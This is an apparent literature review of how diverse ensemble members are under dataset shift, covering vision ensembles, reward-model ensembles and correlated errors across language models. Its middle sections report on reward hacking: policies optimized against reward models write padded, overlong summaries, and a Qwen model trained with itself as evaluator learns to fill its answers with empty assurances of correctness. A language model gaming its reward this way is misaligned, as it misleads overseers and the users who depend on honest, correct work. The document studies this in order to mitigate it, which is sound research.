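BatchEnsemble members share one set of weights, which each member multiplies by its own scaling factors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between four such members rose from 0.002 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.008 under severe corruption. For four separately trained networks, it rose from 0.037 to 0.176. Diversity grew at least fourfold in both cases, but the BatchEnsemble members still differed less on badly corrupted images than the separate networks did on clean ones. On images of house numbers, the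 divergence was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the separate networks. None of these networks was pretrained, so sharing weights caused BatchEnsemble's low diversity. The result may depend on scale, since earlier work with larger networks and longer training found BatchEnsemble more accurate, though it didn't measure diversity.

**Separate heads.** *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* tests five heads on a frozen backbone trained on satellite photographs. The backbone is a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. To stop the heads from making nearly the same decisions, the researchers also trained them to disagree on blurred copies of the training images. They chose blur because it had raised the mutual information between five separately trained networks from 0.023 to as much as 0.288.

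The extra training improved detection of unfamiliar images. With three backbones of five heads each, an unfamiliar image from one dataset had higher mutual information than a familiar one 96.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for heads without the extra training and 95.2% for five separate networks. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the heads with extra training missed 25.8% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 22.4% for the separate networks. Gains were smaller with a second type of backbone. The paper's evidence for collapse is how well the heads detect unfamiliar images, which is only an indirect sign of how often they disagree.

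*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* compares several ensembles built from one pretrained vision transformer. In the paper's method, each member has its own head and its own scaling factor for each feature, so members can differ in how much they rely on a feature but not in which features they learn. The researchers predicted that this variation would be enough for good calibration on corrupted images, which the pretrained transformer can still represent, but not for detecting unfamiliar kinds of objects.

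Another ensemble used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trainable matrices whose output is combined with theirs. The table gives the chance that an image from a very different dataset gets a higher warning score than a familiar image, and the calibration error on familiar images. Each ensemble has four members.

| Built from one pretrained network | Detection: CIFAR-100 | Detection: ImageNet | Calibration error: CIFAR-100 | Calibration error: ImageNet |
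|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 80.3% | 88.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Separately fine-tuned copies | 81.6% | 90.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| LoRA adapters | 85.7% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| Scaling factors | 80.3% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The results fit the prediction. Scaling factors gave the best calibration on familiar images, and their calibration remained good as corruption increased, but on CIFAR-100 they detected unfamiliar images no better than a single network. The researchers observe that detection was better for methods that moved members farther from the pretrained solution. LoRA moved them farthest and scaling factors least. LoRA's calibration was worse on average, but on ImageNet it varied so much between runs that the 6.1% is unreliable. Detection scores depend on more than disagreement between members, so they support this account but don't prove it.

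In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to outline cauliflower and sweet pepper plants in photographs. They froze a pretrained backbone and built an ensemble from several versions of the adapters saved during a single training run. Under dataset shift, this ensemble was about as well calibrated as one built from saved versions of the entire network. That comparison can't show whether shared pretraining reduced diversity, because each ensemble's members came from a single run. The adapters worked best in the feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately, although users of language models usually put them in the attention layers, which combine information between parts.

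Quint's method of perturbing and then adjusting a trained network needs no further training on the task. Applied to a pretrained vision transformer, it lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 81.1% to 80.8%. With this method, an image from a very different dataset had a higher warning score than a familiar one 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.0% when the score came from the original network's confidence. A score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training images reached 92.6% without an ensemble.

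On CIFAR-10, Quint's variants of one network detected unfamiliar images slightly better than five separately trained networks did. That is much better than Fort and colleagues' comparison of variants and independent runs would suggest. The adjustment step may explain the result, since it removes only the differences between variants that show up on familiar data.

Quint also explains that the method will miss a shift if a perturbation's effect on a new input is predictable from its effects on familiar inputs. The adjustment then cancels that effect on the new input too, and the variants agree. In tests on simulated robots, the uncertainty score ranked unfamiliar situations above familiar ones at least 98% of the time for three robots, but only 34% of the time for a humanoid, whose ensemble was usually less uncertain in unfamiliar situations.

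### How much further training is enough

Saxena and colleagues tested models ranging from a linear head on frozen features to networks trained from scratch. With the linear heads, only varying the starting weights reliably made agreement between models fall along with accuracy. With ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, varying the starting head, the data order or the data subset each had this effect. This fits Jordan's finding that long training amplifies any small difference between two runs.

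For language models with all weights fine-tuned, varying the starting head still gave the best predictions, but the advantage was smaller than for CLIP's linear heads. When GPT-2 learned to write out its answers instead of marking them in the passage, any of the three sources of diversity was enough. The researchers suggest that the copies could differ more because they had many more possible outputs to choose from.

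The amount of training doesn't explain every result, however. Lightly fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights didn't make data order a good source of diversity. The prediction error on CIFAR-10-C was 70% with different data orders, compared with 34% with different subsets and 29% with different heads. When the researchers trained only linear heads on GPT-2's frozen features, different subsets worked slightly better than different heads, with an error of 5.3% on SNLI compared with 5.9%.

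More extensive training doesn't make copies of one model as different from each other as separate models are, either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models trained to judge answers. Two judges came from the same 7-billion-weight model, Qwen-2.5, and differed only in the seed used for reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in the same comparison averaged 0.24. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. This result comes from a single pair and doesn't test dataset shift, but it suggests that models still share many errors when only the seed of later training changes.

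Ensembles therefore lose the most diversity when their members share both features and a starting head and then train only briefly. If the starting heads differ, members usually do agree less under shift. Training all the weights for a long time can have the same effect, starting from almost any random difference between members. But neither method gives members features that were missing from both pretraining and the task's data. The copies of BERT had different heads and all their weights were trained, yet none got more than 4% of the passive sentences right.

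## Reward models with shared and separate pretraining

The 100 copies of BERT all came from one pretraining run, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that separately pretrained copies would have varied more. Experiments with reward models test this guess directly. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to improve other language models. Using the scores this way causes dataset shift, because the improved models write answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

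### How optimization causes the shift

The training data for a reward model consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person preferred. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, give it a new head that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it so that the differences between scores predict people's choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

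If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%.

Developers commonly optimize a language model, called the policy, against these scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, measured by the KL divergence. This is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change.

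An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimization favours both kinds. Optimization therefore shifts the answers towards those the reward model misjudges, whereas shifts caused by fog or a new hospital scanner don't particularly tend towards a model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimized policies against them. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

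gain in gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is gone at twice that distance. This decline is known as overoptimization or reward hacking. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

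### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tunings each

An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers. In an early attempt, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement between members was only weakly related to their error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several.

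In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models with shared and separate pretraining, using T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained five models from different seeds at each of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretrain ensemble has five members, each from a different pretraining run, while a fine-tune ensemble has five members from the same run.

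There were three tasks:

- **TL;DR:** summarize a Reddit post. The reward models learned from human preferences between summaries.
- **Helpfulness:** write an assistant's next reply in a conversation, again with human preferences.
- **XSum/NLI:** summarize a news article without adding unsupported claims. These reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

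The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The median and the lowest score make sense only if the members' scores are on the same scale. Preference training doesn't guarantee a shared scale, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

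They judged the optimized answers with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. They also prompted PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, to choose the better answer.

### Divergence before and after optimization

The reward models were almost equally accurate in-distribution. At the largest size, they predicted 71.4% of human preferences on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25 models. The table shows how often two models picked the same summary as the best, first from two and then from 64 summaries by the unoptimized policy.

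| Size | Best of 2: shared pretraining | Best of 2: separate | Best of 64: shared pretraining | Best of 64: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 90.4% | 81.1% | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 88.6% | 78.0% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.9% | 78.1% | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Agreement would fall with more summaries even without a shift, since two random picks match half the time with two summaries and 1.6% of the time with 64. The difference between shared and separate pretraining is more informative. Using different pretraining seeds lowered agreement at every model size, though by less in the largest models, where members with shared pretraining already disagreed more.

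A reward model also overestimates the improvement from picking the best summaries when it shares pretraining with the reward model used to pick them. With the largest models, picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points under the reward model used for picking. The gain was 1.96 points under other reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 under those from different runs.

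For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at regular intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for moving away was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. Some of this growth in disagreement may have occurred because an optimized policy can write five very similar summaries, which are harder to rank consistently.

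### The gain from separate pretraining

Each ensemble averaged its members' scores to pick one of 64 answers on TL;DR and one of 32 on Helpfulness. The next table gives win rates, the share of prompts on which the larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the unoptimized policy.

| Task and size | One reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
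| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed gave about 40% of the improvement that separately pretrained ensembles did. On Helpfulness, they gave 50% to 70%. Model size mattered at least as much. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained models with 770 million weights did about as well as one model with 3 billion. The combining rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

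Single reward models also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks in PaLM 2's ratings. Pretrain ensembles again did better than fine-tune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed larger differences. These are the larger reward model's average scores on Helpfulness when the policy trained against the smallest reward models:

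| Penalty for moving away | One reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three did about equally well. As the penalty weakened, the single model's result declined first, then the fine-tune ensemble's, and finally the pretrain ensemble's. With the largest reward models, however, both kinds of ensemble were still improving by this measure at the weakest penalty. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger T5 model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences fails to detect some of it.

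On XSum/NLI the ensembles helped only a little, and separate pretraining made hardly any difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, which contain few claims that could be wrong.

### Why no member objected to long summaries

On TL;DR, the shared error was in the opposite direction. In the preference data, chosen summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, summaries were about twice as long as before, and far longer than either kind in the data. Policies trained against each member separately also wrote much longer summaries. All five reward models treated length as a sign of quality, despite their separate pretraining.

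An invented example shows why combining scores can't correct this. Suppose three members give a concise summary 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8, and a padded one 1.9, 2.2 and 1.5. The padded summary has both the higher mean (1.87 versus 1.07) and the higher minimum (1.5 versus 0.8). This happens whenever every member scores the padded summary higher. The minimum is higher because the member that gives the padded summary its lowest score gives the concise one an even lower score. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helps only if the members differ much more about the padded summary, and here they don't.

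Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the point in general form. They split each member's error on an answer into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent and there are *J* members,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / *J*

expected disagreement = own variance × (*J* − 1) / *J*

If both variances are 1, increasing the ensemble from one member to five reduces the first quantity from 2 to 1.2, and adding more members can't bring it below 1. Disagreement between members doesn't depend on the shared variance, just as the spread of numerical predictions doesn't depend on the true answer. No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared part either.

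Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful because it selects for answers with large errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an ensemble's members are independent draws from one training process, then as the ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one that would result from using that process's average score. If the average is correct, the ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit. If the process tends to overrate long answers, a larger ensemble only brings the optimized policy closer to one that writes long answers.

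### Stronger benefits with a synthetic judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

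Best-of-*n* sampling showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per prompt when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance between members from their mean. Gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, or 75% with the reversed labels. The plain mean did overoptimize when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or subtracting the variance term prevented overoptimization when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

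The judge is a likelier explanation for these better results than greater diversity or weaker optimization. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the preferences and graded the outcome, so whatever it overrated counted as good. If it scored long answers too highly, reward models that learned to do the same were not counted as wrong. The remaining errors came from small models, limited data and random label reversals, and were probably less consistent across members than a bias in human preferences would be. Greater diversity can't explain the better results, since the members were of the same kind as in a fine-tune ensemble. Weaker optimization can't explain the best-of-*n* results either, because Eisenstein and colleagues never chose from more than 64 answers.

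Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also inspected the answers for particular faults. They also note that they trained policies roughly to convergence at each penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues recorded scores during training, when a policy may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its distance from the starting policy. This difference probably matters less, since ensembles in the synthetic setup remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

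Diversity also grew in the synthetic experiments. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance between members almost tripled. With reversed labels, the variance started higher and rose about two and a half times, but it rose only about 20% when the objective penalized variance. The penalty evidently kept the policy near answers on which the members agreed, whether or not those answers were good.

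### Newer reward models and different base models

Much of the later work tries to reduce the compute and memory that ensembles need. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one reward model with 1.3 billion weights and got about the same gold scores as with three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including adapters on a shared model and averages of several models' weights. In all these designs, pretraining is still shared. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still warns that all members may make consistent errors on unfamiliar answers.

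Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three model families on school mathematics problems, choosing from 32 answers by a small language model. Averaging the five scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the lowest score instead of the mean gave no statistically significant improvement. In another test, four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models.

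There is better evidence that the choice of pretrained model still matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, with between 2 and 27 billion weights. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama favored words about achievement, such as "success".

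To isolate the cause, the researchers trained small reward models on both bases with identical preference data. The difference was largest early in training, and about 100,000 preference pairs mostly removed it. The same amount of data did not close the gap between either base and Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models by other researchers still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may have preserved more of the original model. Christian and colleagues didn't build ensembles, but their results suggest that ensemble members built on one base would share its leanings, and that mixing bases would reveal some of those leanings as disagreement.

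Using a new pretraining seed is a much smaller change than using a different base model. All the T5 models in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues were pretrained on the same web corpus, C4. None completed a full pass through it, so each was trained on a different sample of its text. The models also had the same architecture and pretraining objective, and for each task they were trained on the same labelled examples. The comparison therefore shows the value of a separate pretraining run, not of a different corpus, and it covers only models with up to 3 billion weights.

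Different base models don't guarantee protection either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. Its reward was the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be right.

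The researchers then averaged the judgements of the Qwen model itself and three models from other developers, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because most of the evaluators accepted the same kind of empty reasoning. Accuracy declined only slightly when the Qwen model judged alone but saw the correct answer to 1% of the questions. The four evaluators were general language models rather than reward models trained on preferences, and one was the model in training, so the ensemble result may not fully apply to reward models.

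## Language models from different developers on unfamiliar questions

Rentschler and Roberts combined four evaluators from four developers, yet most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning. People who use one company's language model to check another's usually hope that different training will lead to different errors. Several large studies have measured how much the models' errors overlap. Far fewer studies have measured whether the overlap grows as questions become less familiar, partly because it is hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar.

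### What counts as unfamiliar

An experimenter who trains a network on photographs and tests it on sketches knows that the sketches are new to it, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a question is new to a leading language model. Developers disclose little about their training data, which cover much of the public web. A wrong answer doesn't show that the question was new either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists unfamiliar prompts as one source of errors, but suggests that when models miscount the letters in a word, weakness in the models themselves may matter more, since reasoning models count correctly.

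Researchers therefore rely on substitutes:

- **Events after the training cutoff**, the date at which a model's training data end. Time is a reasonable proxy for shift. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the average content of a single web corpus can drift over the years by about as much as some separate corpora differ from each other.
- **Altered versions of known questions.** *CoLoTa* (2025) rewrites common-sense questions so that they concern obscure people, places or things instead of well-known ones. The accuracy of strong models such as OpenAI's o1 fell on the rewritten questions, but they attempted an answer almost as often.
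- **Specialist domains**, such as the law of one country.
- **Invented content**, such as made-up scientific concepts, which no training data could have covered.

Obscure subjects seem to be hard for all models. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), every model tested wrote less accurate English text about rare subjects than about popular ones. But the drop can be tiny. *CommonWhy* (2026) compares questions that need the same reasoning about popular and obscure subjects, and its best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 68.5% on popular subjects and 67.9% on obscure ones.

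### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest measurement of overlap. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
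| Same wrong answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on Helm. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. But this baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often both models err, so it isn't a joint failure rate.

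In a regression, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement on wrong answers on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. The coefficients also imply that if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises from 60% to 74% on Helm but only from 40% to 45% on Hugging Face.

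Models from different companies may not have been developed separately. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### Similarity beyond chance

More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

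CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over questions. For questions with *k* options, chance agreement is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. If both averages are 80% and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.65. Two such models that actually agree on 80% of questions have a CAPA of about 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike error correlation, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

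Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, did not seem enough to restore diversity.

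Models can become more similar and still fail together less often. If two models each err on 40% of questions with an error correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 23%. If their successors each err on 10% with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. In either case, the second model is also wrong on more than half of the questions the first gets wrong, so it has hardly improved as a check.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlation in newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 15 models and a mix of nearly solved tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. Mixing models had a larger advantage over asking one model repeatedly. On a harder test, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with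 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also finds that agreement across independently trained models can identify correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of a solution.

A clear drop in error correlation may barely reduce how often two models fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They judged each claim with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models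 fail also depends on each model's error rate, and a model from another family may be less accurate.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions have answers that didn't exist when people wrote the questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

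These correlations overstate the case, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve "yes". The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast has a variance of 1/12. The forecasters share only the outcome, so their errors have a correlation of

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters who have nothing in common would thus score almost the same as the three language models. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. A fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

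Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, since the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged a question as likely leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and 27.1% of the questions met this criterion. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78, and the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, where 0.25 is the score for always answering 50%. The filter also removes questions that were simply easy and keeps those whose answers only one or two of the models had memorized, so it can't replace a comparison of questions from before and after the cutoff.

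*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 100 questions about events after their cutoffs, to avoid leakage. Answers from different model families were positively correlated, and no way of combining them did better than chance. The failure of voting is not by itself evidence of shared errors, because if each model is right only half the time, a majority vote is also right half the time even when the models err independently.

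### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

Developer and architecture explain only part of the overlap, and many developers keep their architectures secret. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text instead. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much structure each pair's responses had in common by compressing them:

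compression distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,700 bytes together, their distance is 0.7. If compressing them together saves nothing, the distance is 1. Responses can also compress alike because they have similar lengths or use the same characters, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes within each response, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could predict.

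They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated tests. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions that at least one got wrong and measured how much more often than chance both chose the same wrong answer. They estimated the chance rate from the other 36 models' errors on each question, to account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Pairs of models whose responses were more distinct by the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), so the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

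The measure was still useful for choosing ensembles. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under majority voting, these gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy, and slightly more correct ones. An operator can compute the measure without labelled questions. It predicts which models will share errors, but Tieman and Markou didn't test whether models share more errors on unfamiliar questions.

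### What independent models would have done

Every claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that a reasonable change of baseline can remove most of the apparent excess agreement. They reanalyse data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

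The simplest baseline uses only the models' overall accuracies, and so treats every question as equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that two models have these invented error rates:

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both wrong, if errors are independent within each half | 1% | 25% | 13% |

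The simple baseline ignores the two halves and predicts that both models will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. If the researchers observe 11%, they will conclude that the models fail together too often, with an error correlation of (0.11 − 0.09) / 0.21 ≈ 0.10. If they allow for difficulty, they should expect 13%, so the same 11% means that the models fail together less often than independent models would.

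Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, because real questions don't come labeled by difficulty. On Helm, accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation between models and made some of it slightly negative. The excess also shrank on Hugging Face.

Differences in question difficulty matter even when a single model answers the same question many times. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a baseline that gave every question the same average difficulty. In three of four settings, the baseline predicted a consensus on a wrong answer at most 0.6% of the time, while the observed rates ranged from 42% to 60%.

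A richer baseline isn't always better. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent. The difficulty estimates also come from the models, so if all the models in a study have learned the same misconception, the questions it affects will look hard, and the baseline will treat the shared errors as expected.

The choice of models can hide an overlap in their errors. When Jo and colleagues estimated how difficult each question was from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors looked almost unrelated. As they added other developers' models to the estimate, the correlation among OpenAI's models became visible. Similarly, the errors of 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes seemed unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model, which got different cases wrong.

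Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models share errors beyond what ability and difficulty explain, because the models cluster by developer. For Helm, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect the overlap. They advise researchers to choose a baseline for theoretical reasons, use a varied set of models and questions, and check whether the conclusion survives other reasonable baselines.

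In the invented example, a model and its backup are both wrong on 11% of questions whichever baseline is right, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If the questions are hard for every model, replacing the backup with another developer's model will achieve little, but if the two models share a misconception that others lack, it may help a lot. This problem affects Tieman and Markou's result less because they compared pairs of models that all answered the same questions.

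### Whether overlap changes with familiarity

The leaderboard studies show that models often choose the same wrong answers, whatever the reason. To find out whether they do so more or less often under dataset shift, researchers would have to test the same models on familiar and unfamiliar questions of similar format and difficulty. Few studies appear to have done this, and the closest comparisons also change the difficulty of the questions, the format of the answers or the subject.

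Harder questions have given mixed results. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on them. Chen found that the error correlation among the same 15 models was lower on MMLU-Pro (0.38) than on the nearly solved tests (0.46). In both cases, all 15 models were wrong on about 3% of questions, but that was only 16 and 6 questions. Chen notes that nearly solved tests tend to inflate error correlation. The few errors left on them may be concentrated on unusually hard or mislabelled questions. A question's difficulty also doesn't determine whether it is familiar.

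Chen also altered known questions while keeping their content. On 79 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one model answered each question correctly when the models could choose from a list of options. Without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of the questions, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Joint failure clearly rose, but lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If 20 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.3%, so removing the options would increase joint failure even if the models' knowledge overlapped no more than before.

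Models can make many of the same mistakes on specialist questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the correct models were outvoted on about 14% of questions. The 87% can't be compared directly with the 60% on Helm, because the models and questions differ. Showing that unfamiliar subjects change how often models share mistakes would require testing the same models on comparable questions about more familiar subjects.

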